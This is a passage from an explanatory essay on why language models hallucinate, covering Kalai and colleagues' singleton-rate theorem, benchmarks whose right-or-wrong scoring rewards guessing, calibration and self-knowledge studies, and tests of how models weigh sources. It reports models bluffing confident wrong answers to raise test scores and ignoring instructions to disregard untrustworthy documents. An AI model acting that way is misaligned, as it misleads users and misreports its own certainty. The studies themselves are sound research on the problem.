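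Kalai and colleagues apply this to training text. Their singleton rate is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose the text contains ten million statements of birthdays. Eight million are about 400,000 well-known people, each mentioned 20 times, and the other two million are each about a different person, so the singleton rate is 20 percent. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20 percent of their questions will concern someone the model has never read about. The model can only guess those birthdays, and will be right one time in 365.

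The theorem for facts of this kind states that, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which for birthdays is 364. The third term allows for chance in which facts end up in the training text. With ten million statements and perfect calibration, the bound is 15.3 percent. With a billion statements and the same singleton rate, it rises to 18.9 percent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method would have an error rate close to the bound, at most 20.4 percent with ten million statements.

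They summarise the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of them. The 20 percent is a share of the statements in the text, not of the people. In the example, five people in six appear only once, but the singleton rate is still 20 percent. The model can still be right about those people, since it may have memorised a birthday from a single obituary. The unavoidable errors concern people who don't appear at all, and the singletons only help to estimate how often such people will come up.

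The theorem therefore describes the case in which the model has no information to go on. Smith and colleagues got poorer references on topics with a small literature, which is consistent with the theorem but only indirect evidence for it.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. This strengthens the result, because Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors from a model trained on real text. However, it also leaves out models that repeat myths from their training text. The researchers mention this case as "garbage in, garbage out" but do not analyze it formally.

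The theorem about singletons also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing else a model knows would help it work out the answer. Birthdays are nearly arbitrary, but spelling follows patterns, and a model that has learned those of English can spell words it has rarely seen. The theorem further assumes that there is only one way to state each fact, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text answers. The researchers call this last assumption unrealistic, but expect more errors where it fails.

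A later theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out an oddity in the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. The framework counts any statement that can occur in the documents as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

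The 2025 paper instead defines errors as plausible falsehoods. If all the training text is true, a falsehood can't have come from it, so every falsehood is also a claim without a source. But real training text contains falsehoods, such as the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains, so a model can repeat a false claim that has many sources. It can also make a true claim without a source, by guessing a birthday correctly.

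The 2025 paper also allows for questions and for answers such as "I don't know", which the 2024 version left out. Other theorists, including Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, have studied a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

Even with the facts it needs, a model may fail to tell valid statements from errors because it is unsuited to the task. In the 1980s, many language models predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only the words "out of". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK",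 which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted correctly. More information wouldn't have helped DeepSeek-V3, since the word was in the question.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the model that Zucchet and colleagues trained favoured particular wrong values for unfamiliar people. Its error rate on those people would have been about the same if it had spread its probability evenly across the possible values.

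### Why calibration matters

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion, reached by many writers, that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It could use a calculator for arithmetic, look up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

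The bound does not force this system to make errors because the system is badly calibrated, as measured by δ. In an extreme case, a model might write only "I don't know", even if that response made up just 5 percent of its training examples. The response would then make up 100 percent of the model's output, so δ would be 0.95. That is large enough to reduce the lower bound to zero, which is also the model's error rate.

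Pretraining discourages such a solution. Suppose the statements a model would accept make up 70 percent of what it writes but only 60 percent of the training text. Lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would then reduce the average penalty for wrong predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the penalty changes as this adjustment begins. A model that has finished training and is flexible enough to make the adjustment should therefore have a δ close to zero.

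This is weak calibration, since it concerns a single threshold, and a model with no information that gave every statement the same probability would pass. But it is enough for the proof. It also suggests why a pretrained model seldom writes "I don't know" about a birthday. The model learns to write that phrase about as often as people do in similar text, and people rarely write that they don't know when someone was born.

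Post-training doesn't have to preserve the calibration that pretraining produces. The theorem allows it to move the probability from the 365 dates to "I don't know". OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, often abstains. So the theorem alone doesn't explain why a finished model would still invent birthdays.

### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is 60 percent sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points for giving it and none for saying it doesn't know. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Under this scoring, leaving a blank never scores better than guessing.

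Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. The guesser scores 64 and the abstainer 60, although the guesser has stated 36 falsehoods. A developer choosing by score would pick the guesser. Precise answers also have an advantage, since "30 September" might get the point, while "sometime in autumn" probably would not.

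Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

They propose to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

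p − (1 − p) × k

A blank scores zero, so the model should answer only if this is positive. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence t, set the expected score to zero at p = t. Then t = (1 − t) × k, which gives:

k = t/(1 − t)

The table shows what this means for the model that is 60 percent sure.

| Points lost for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
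|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75 percent as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

For random birthdays, a tiny penalty would do. Anything above 1/364 of a point makes the guess a losing bet.

India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine subtract points for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that the penalty for an error is clear. Whatever the threshold, the best policy is then to answer only when confidence is above it. This assumes that a model can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. They also want to change the popular tests, including programming tests, because developers could easily ignore a separate test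 for hallucination. Search doesn't remove the problem, because when it fails to settle a question, guessing still improves a model's expected score on tests that don't penalize errors.

People also bluff in exams, but Kalai and colleagues note that they learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, where someone who makes up birthdays will soon be embarrassed. Errors can also reduce trust, as they did for the preschoolers who heard a woman call a brush a plate and were then less willing to believe her about the next object. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong doesn't penalize a model for bluffing, and a wrong answer doesn't affect how the model's next answer is judged.

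These tests clearly reward guessing, but it is less certain that this is why models guess. The survey of ten tests covers how outsiders score models, not how developers train them, and a model might keep guessing because its training text contains so few admissions of ignorance. Kim and colleagues used a simple instruction to make some models express doubt more often, which shows that the habit is easy to change in those models but fits either explanation. A convincing test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with penalties for errors and one without, and compare how often they guessed.

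### How often current models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed the benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to penalise bad guesses. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer them without searching the web. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

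The benchmark's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Because this total leaves out correct answers, the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

The results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 show how much the denominator matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the model had attempted 93.4 percent of the questions and answered 67.2 percent correctly, the highest accuracy it had measured. The hallucination rate was 72.6 percent, but this is a share of the 32.8 percent of questions that the model did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 24 percent of all questions. Excluding partial answers and refusals, about 26 percent of its answers were wrong.

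A model that knows more answers isn't always better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its original 6,000 questions with a harder set of 3,000, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.1 again had the highest accuracy at the start of November, 68 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with 54 against Fable's 46. These scores imply that Fable gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Carbon gave about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. When Carbon didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 11 percent of the time, which is its hallucination rate. Fable's rate works out at about 69 percent.

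Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. It did not have one of the three best net scores, so it can have answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly. A low rate alone is no sign of knowledge, because a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1 percent. Almost all of its responses that weren't correct must have been refusals or partial answers.

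A model can also improve on both measures at once. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. When Astra failed to give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about half the time.

The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10 percent of the total weight and avoiding hallucination another 5 percent. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and abstains on the rest. One more right answer would raise its overall score by 0.1 points and one wrong answer would lower it by 0.125, so the model should guess only if it is more than about 56 percent sure. But four of the other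 tests, which together carry 45 percent of the weight, still give credit only for a right answer or a working program.

These rates come from questions chosen to be hard, and Artificial Analysis removed many of the easy ones in October, so they don't show how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks an ordinary question. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff then scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and doubt, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

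Full Fact describes its results in words and gives no rate of wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages from AA-Omniscience. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or gave a rule that holds in one part of the United Kingdom as if it held everywhere. In one case, a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

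Most of these mistakes have a source, unlike an invented birthday. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate is repeating a figure that was once correct. Better guesses about its own ignorance might not help, because it may have read the old figure many times. The chatbot would need to know how old the figure is and whether the rate has changed since.

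## Can a model tell what it has learned from what it has made up?

A woman who is asked for a colleague's birthday may be fairly sure it is in June without knowing why. She may recognise the colleague's name, which shows only that she knows something about him. She may also remember whether he told her the date or she guessed it after seeing a cake. People often have one of these kinds of self-knowledge without the others, and only the last is source monitoring. Researchers have tested language models for all three.

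### Asking a model to mark its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied whether Anthropic's models of the time could judge their own answers. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as the measure of its confidence.

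The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, generally gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. It did better on short questions when the researchers also showed it several of its other attempts at the same question. Without a few worked examples, its confidence was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent.

The researchers also trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They collected 30 of its answers to each of many trivia questions and used the share that were right as the target. Researchers often evaluate such predictions with a ranking score called AUROC, which here is the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher confidence than one it can't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

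The model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing short programs and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Its confidence rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, even though it was trained only on questions without documents.

A model's predictions of whether it will answer correctly might reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what that model knows. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two similarly capable models trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge.

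### Asking the same question ten times

A model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it, while a model that is guessing will often change its answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turns this into a measurement. Farquhar and colleagues had a model answer each question ten times, then used a second program to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy is then:

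H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers agree, H is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is about 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. The full method also uses the model's own probabilities, but this simpler version works about as well.

The researchers asked LLaMA 2, an older model from Meta, what the protein STARD10 does. Its first answer was that the protein inhibits a growth pathway. Further attempts gave different functions: organising the cell's skeleton, regulating the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and breaking down fats. STARD10 actually carries fats within cells. Each answer was fluent and specific, so a reader who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

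Across 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy had an average ranking score of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true, as Kadavath and colleagues did, scored 0.70. But semantic entropy can fail to group answers that agree. When LLaMA 2 dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

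Consistent errors are a more serious limitation. If a model says in all ten attempts that people use only 10 percent of their brains, the semantic entropy is zero, as it is for a well-known fact. The researchers say their method is not meant to detect errors a model has learned from its training data.

### What good calibration leaves out

A model that is right 60 percent of the time could state 60 percent confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but a user would not know which answers to doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that this gap explains why hallucinations persist. In their view, models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack.

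In the paper's simulation, a well-calibrated model is wrong 25 percent of the time. To lower its error rate to 5 percent, it must withhold its least confident answers, many of which are right. The table shows how many right answers it loses.

| Ranking score | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% |

In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, ranking scores for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. The researchers therefore propose that models keep giving uncertain answers but word them to match their internal uncertainty. "I'm not sure" would then mean that the model might well answer differently if asked again. This requires a model to detect its own uncertainty, which is easier than detecting falsehood. Yona and colleagues accept that their proposal would not correct confident errors such as the myth about the brain.

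They also discuss the objection that models may contain a better signal of truth that researchers haven't yet learned to read. They doubt that such a signal covers obscure facts, but present their own view as a conjecture.

Some newer results look better than the simulation's. On the current AA-Omniscience test by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59 of every 100 questions correctly, compared with 68 for Claude Fable 5.1, but gave far fewer wrong answers. If Carbon could have answered no more questions correctly than Fable did, it lost at most 9 of 68 right answers by being cautious. But Carbon may have been able to answer more and withheld more right answers, so this only hints that models have become better at recognising which questions they can't answer correctly.

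### How sure are current models?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions involved calculation or imagining moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

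The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

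A human volunteer scored 0.105, close to the two best models, but the volunteer's confidence did much more to separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores are close because the Brier score also improves when more answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 percent of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 percent confidence on every question. The volunteer was right 70.5 percent of the time and would have scored 0.208 by the same method. The volunteer also had internet access and a minute per question, and presumably knew which answers came from a web page and which were guesses. One person is a small sample, but remembering a source provides this kind of advantage.

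A model's calibration can vary greatly between tasks. Three studies from 2026 tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

- In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most of the models from a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points.
- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested AI agents on answering questions, it put almost all its answers between 90 and 100 on a confidence scale of 0 to 100. Claude Fable 5 used the scale more informatively.
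- In mathematics, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had the Ultra version list 100 unsolved conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it gave itself an average chance of 61.7 percent. It solved nine, or 10.3 percent.

The model solved nine open problems, which is impressive, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. The forecasts were still informative, with a ranking score of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and five of the other 70. The ranking score is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of them closely related. The way the problems were selected may also have exaggerated the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates most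 highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* also examined wrong answers from six companies' models in the buried-evidence part of its test. Under the original scoring, the models stated 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72 percent, with a confidence of at least 80. A provisional rescoring reduced this share to about half.

### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

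A model can also draw on whether it recognises the subject of a question, a simpler clue than the likely accuracy of its answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. When researchers artificially strengthened these patterns, they could make the model refuse a question it would otherwise have answered.

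Lindsey and colleagues traced how such recognition affects the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual user-assistant conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". But when they used that format to ask which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

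The difference came from a circuit, a set of connected features (patterns of activity that the researchers could match to a recognisable idea). A group of "can't answer" features was active by default when the model acted as an assistant, and an unfamiliar name strengthened them. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

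The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

This also helps explain why Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a colleague on their team, Claude answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper. Karpathy's name activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. That was enough to prevent a refusal, even though the model couldn't produce a paper he had written. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large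 language model* calls the error a misfire, in which a familiar name leads the model to produce a plausible answer.

Familiarity doesn't guarantee truth either. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a small Google model that confidently answered, in Arabic, that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai. Changing the model's familiarity features affected this wrong answer much as it affected correct ones.

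The circuit resembles the human "feeling of knowing" that Joseph Hart studied, which repetition can make unreliable. In both cases, familiarity takes the place of checking the facts. But people can report the feeling and still withhold an answer, as when someone says, "I know this, give me a minute." In the Karpathy example, recognition removed the refusal, and the model immediately invented an answer.

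The evidence for the circuit comes from a few examples in one model. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features well beyond their normal range to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Tests with invented names show how much models differ in this ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 3,000 questions that the models probably could not answer. A quarter were about invented people, places, works and ideas. The rest were about events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or a detail that the researchers had blanked out of a document. The models could not search the web or write out their reasoning first.

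GPT-4o mini stated a falsehood without qualification on 65 percent of the questions, Claude 5 Sonnet on 16 percent and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 11 percent. These figures come from automated labels, which showed larger differences between models than human judgements did. The models' combined scores for caution, avoiding falsehoods and calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 on the invented names, a wider range than on any other type of question.

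Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most cautious of the 14 models, but when it answered without qualification, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 14 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Declining when appropriate seems to be a different skill from judging the accuracy of one's answers. Detecting that a document lacks a detail may be a third skill, since Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented names but eleventh on the blanked-out documents.

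### Whose word was it?

In a long conversation, some information comes from the user and some from the model. If the model confuses the two, it may later treat its own mistake as something the user said. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models had no explicit way to distinguish text the models had written from text someone else had supplied. Markers in the prompt now help chatbots somewhat by showing where each speaker's turn begins.

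Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human test of reality monitoring. In half the trials, the model received a pair of related words and had to copy the second; in the rest, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. It then classified the second word as coming from outside or from itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

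In the first experiment, the models judged each word right after writing it. All six correctly identified every word of their own. Their scores for words they had been given ranged from about chance to 100 percent, partly because some models failed to copy the word. Gemma 3 12B, the smallest, miscopied 63 percent of the given words in one version of the task. If a model replaces the user's word with its own, the right answer is no longer clear.

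The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the word was still visible and the models didn't have to remember anything. The models also tended to claim words as their own, and a model that always did so would also have scored 100 percent on its own words.

In the second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 word pairs before answering questions about where the words came from. In some conversations, they received feedback after each response. The table shows how often they identified the source correctly, averaged over all six models.

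| Condition | Words the model received | Words the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 38% |
| Feedback | 57% | 57% |
| Overall | 66% | 48% |

The models now did better on external words. Ranjan and colleagues consider this consistent with the richer detail in people's memories of things they perceived. But without feedback, the models also labeled 62 percent of their own words "external", so much of their success with external words came from a habit of giving that answer. After correcting for such habits, most of the models could barely tell the two kinds of word apart. People tested on the same word lists also tended to mistake their own words for ones they had been given, though people in such studies usually do well above chance.

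Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. Without feedback, it told the sources apart in the shorter task as well as someone who favours neither answer and gets about 84 percent right. Feedback made the average scores more even but did not raise them overall, and its effect varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B became worse than chance, as if it had swapped the two labels.

Confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy in the second experiment. Within a conversation, the models' average confidence in right and wrong judgements differed by a thousandth of a point on the six-point scale. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether it was right. With feedback, Llama 3.3 70B became better at identifying sources in the shorter task, but its confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong. In the earlier human study with these word lists, people judging words they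 had imagined were also as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

All six models were open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, well behind the leading models of late 2026. The researchers also left the maximum prompt length at the software's default. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, the model would no longer have had access to some of the early words.

### Do models lack source monitoring?

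Llama 3.3 70B did fairly well after a delay in the word-pair experiments, so weak source monitoring isn't built into every model of this kind, and larger models may do better. The results still give a reason to be careful in long conversations, because a model that makes up a detail early on may later present it as something the user said. The experiments tested single words, so they cannot show how often this happens with facts.

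The experiments also concern conversations, whose text normally still exists, so someone who wants to know who first mentioned a date can scroll up and look. Facts learned in training have no such transcript. Studies of training provide the evidence that models keep little record of where those facts came from. For example, Krasheninnikov and colleagues failed to recover which tag had introduced an alias in the usual word order.

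A model may still be able to work out that it has invented something. People judge whether they imagined something by the qualities of the memory, since their memories don't come labelled "imagined" either. A model might use clues such as an unfamiliar name or several answers that seem about equally likely. The ranking scores of 0.7 to 0.85 suggest that such clues are informative but far from decisive. A model that used them well could often recognise that it was guessing a birthday.

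These clues are much less useful for judging whether something a model did learn is true. A model that has learned the myth about the brain will recognize the subject and give the same answer each time, just as it would if the claim had come from neuroscientists.

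## How well does a model judge the sources it is shown?

A model usually states facts it learned in training without a source, but a document in its prompt often comes with one. When a chatbot searches the web, it may receive a government page, a tabloid article and a forum post, each with its web address. If they disagree, the chatbot is much like a child who hears two women give different names for a brush, and researchers can test whether it gives more weight to the better source.

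### A claim from a news site

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Learn2Discern. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numeric answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a certain news site had given a certain figure, and asked, "What do you think now?" The figure was either the correct answer or that answer multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. The 132 news sites were real and varied in popularity and reliability, with reliability scores taken from earlier work that combined several published ratings.

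Call the model's first answer P₁, its second answer P₂, the site's claim C and the true value T. The test uses two quantities:

movement: Δ = |P₁ − P₂|

improvement: I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

Improvement is positive when the site's claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer was. If R is the site's reliability, the two scores are:

source discernment = ρ(Δ, R)

truth discernment = ρ(Δ, I)

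Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the model always moves further for more reliable sites (or for better claims), 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

Suppose a country has 40 pupils per teacher and the model first answers 30. One site gives 40, which would cut the model's error from 10 to 0, an improvement of 10. Another gives 20, which would raise the error from 10 to 20, an improvement of −10. A model that moves to 35 after the first claim and to 25 after the second has moved by 5 both times, so it shows no truth discernment. Moving to 38 and 29 instead would show much better truth discernment. If the site that gave 40 was also the more reliable one, answers of 38 and 29 would show source discernment too.

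Over almost 670,000 trials, source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. Between trials with the same question and the same size of error, the models moved further for the more reliable site 51 or 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Their movement correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), though both correlations are tiny.

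Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. The model began with a wrong answer and moved towards the truth in 21 percent of all trials, and moved further from it in 22 percent. The models were better at keeping an answer that was already right. When a site contradicted a correct answer, GPT-5 kept it 92 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53 percent.

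A model can get a negative score for truth discernment without preferring falsehoods. Suppose the model that answered 30 always moves halfway to whatever number it is shown. A site that gives 40 moves it by 5, but a site that gives 120 moves it by 45, so the worse claim has the larger effect. The score for sources doesn't have this bias, because the researchers paired sites with claims at random.

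Low source discernment could mean that the models lack information about which sites are reliable, or that they have it but don't use it. To find out, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each site before answering again, and to change their answers more for reliable sites. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some information about reliability. Source discernment rose to 0.09, or 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings. The second figure is much higher but still well short of full compliance with the instruction, so both explanations seem partly right.

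Asking models to consider whether their first answer was correct made them more likely to keep it when it was right, and asking them to reason step by step improved truth discernment. Telling them to weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule improved source discernment, but they then gave up more of their right answers.

The researchers surveyed 299 American chatbot users, most of whom agreed that a model should change its answer more when the source is more reliable. They did not give people the same task as the models, and few people could rank 132 news sites by reliability. A site's general reliability may also be a poor guide to whether it has copied a statistic correctly, so the models' indifference to it may be partly reasonable.

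### Two sources that disagree

Three-year-olds are easy to fool when they hear from only one person, but they can often choose the better of two people who disagree. Models show a similar difference between judging a single source and choosing between two that conflict.

*Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers first measured the probability it gave to one version when neither table had a source, then measured it again with sources attached:

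source preference = P(version A, with sources) − P(version A, without sources)

If a model assigns version A a 50 percent probability without sources, and 70 percent when version A comes from a government agency and version B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. The researchers invented the sources too, so a model could judge them only by type.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. In the combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulation and users with more followers, which fits the small effect of popularity in Learn2Discern.

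Repetition could reverse these preferences. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice and the government table once, every model favoured the user's version. The table below gives the average size of the change in preference, compared with showing each version once from one source.

| How the weaker version appeared | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 34 points |
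| Two tables, from the same user | 30 points |
| One table, credited to two users | 6 points |

A careful reader would trust a claim more if two independent users made it than if one user made it twice. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many users had made the claim. Repetition makes statements seem truer to people as well, but here the model was shown both copies under the same username.

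Telling the models that repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original order of sources. Training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by almost 80 percent, including for kinds of source not in the training examples.

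*The SMeL Test* directly compares one source with two. Its documents imitate the style of particular websites, and each has a web address. In one example, an encyclopedia entry gives a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story recalls it as $9.5 billion. The institute is invented, so the model cannot know the answer from training. In every task, the instructions told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

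The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the first task, only the fan fiction contained an answer, and the model should have replied "I don't know." In the other tasks, the model also had an entry in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It had to either answer a question on which the two documents disagreed or write a summary without using the fan fiction.

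| Model | Fan fiction alone | Two conflicting documents | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When an encyclopedia and a story disagreed, OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia. But when it had only the story, it repeated the story's figure nearly every time. So it could tell the two kinds of document apart, but it still used a bad source when it had no better one. Training that rewards any answer over "I don't know" would produce this pattern.

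All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly. Those that write out their reasoning before answering came closer to acting on that judgement, but still didn't do so reliably. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that "Fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source", then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

The models may also have relied on the documents' style. With real news articles, which look more alike, Gemini's failure rate on conflicting documents rose from an average of 9 percent to 24 percent. But it replied "I don't know" 22 percent of the time, which the test counts as a failure, so it seems to have rarely chosen the wrong article. When the researchers asked why it had declined, it usually answered that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, even though it had not used that article's answer.

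### Advice that should count for nothing

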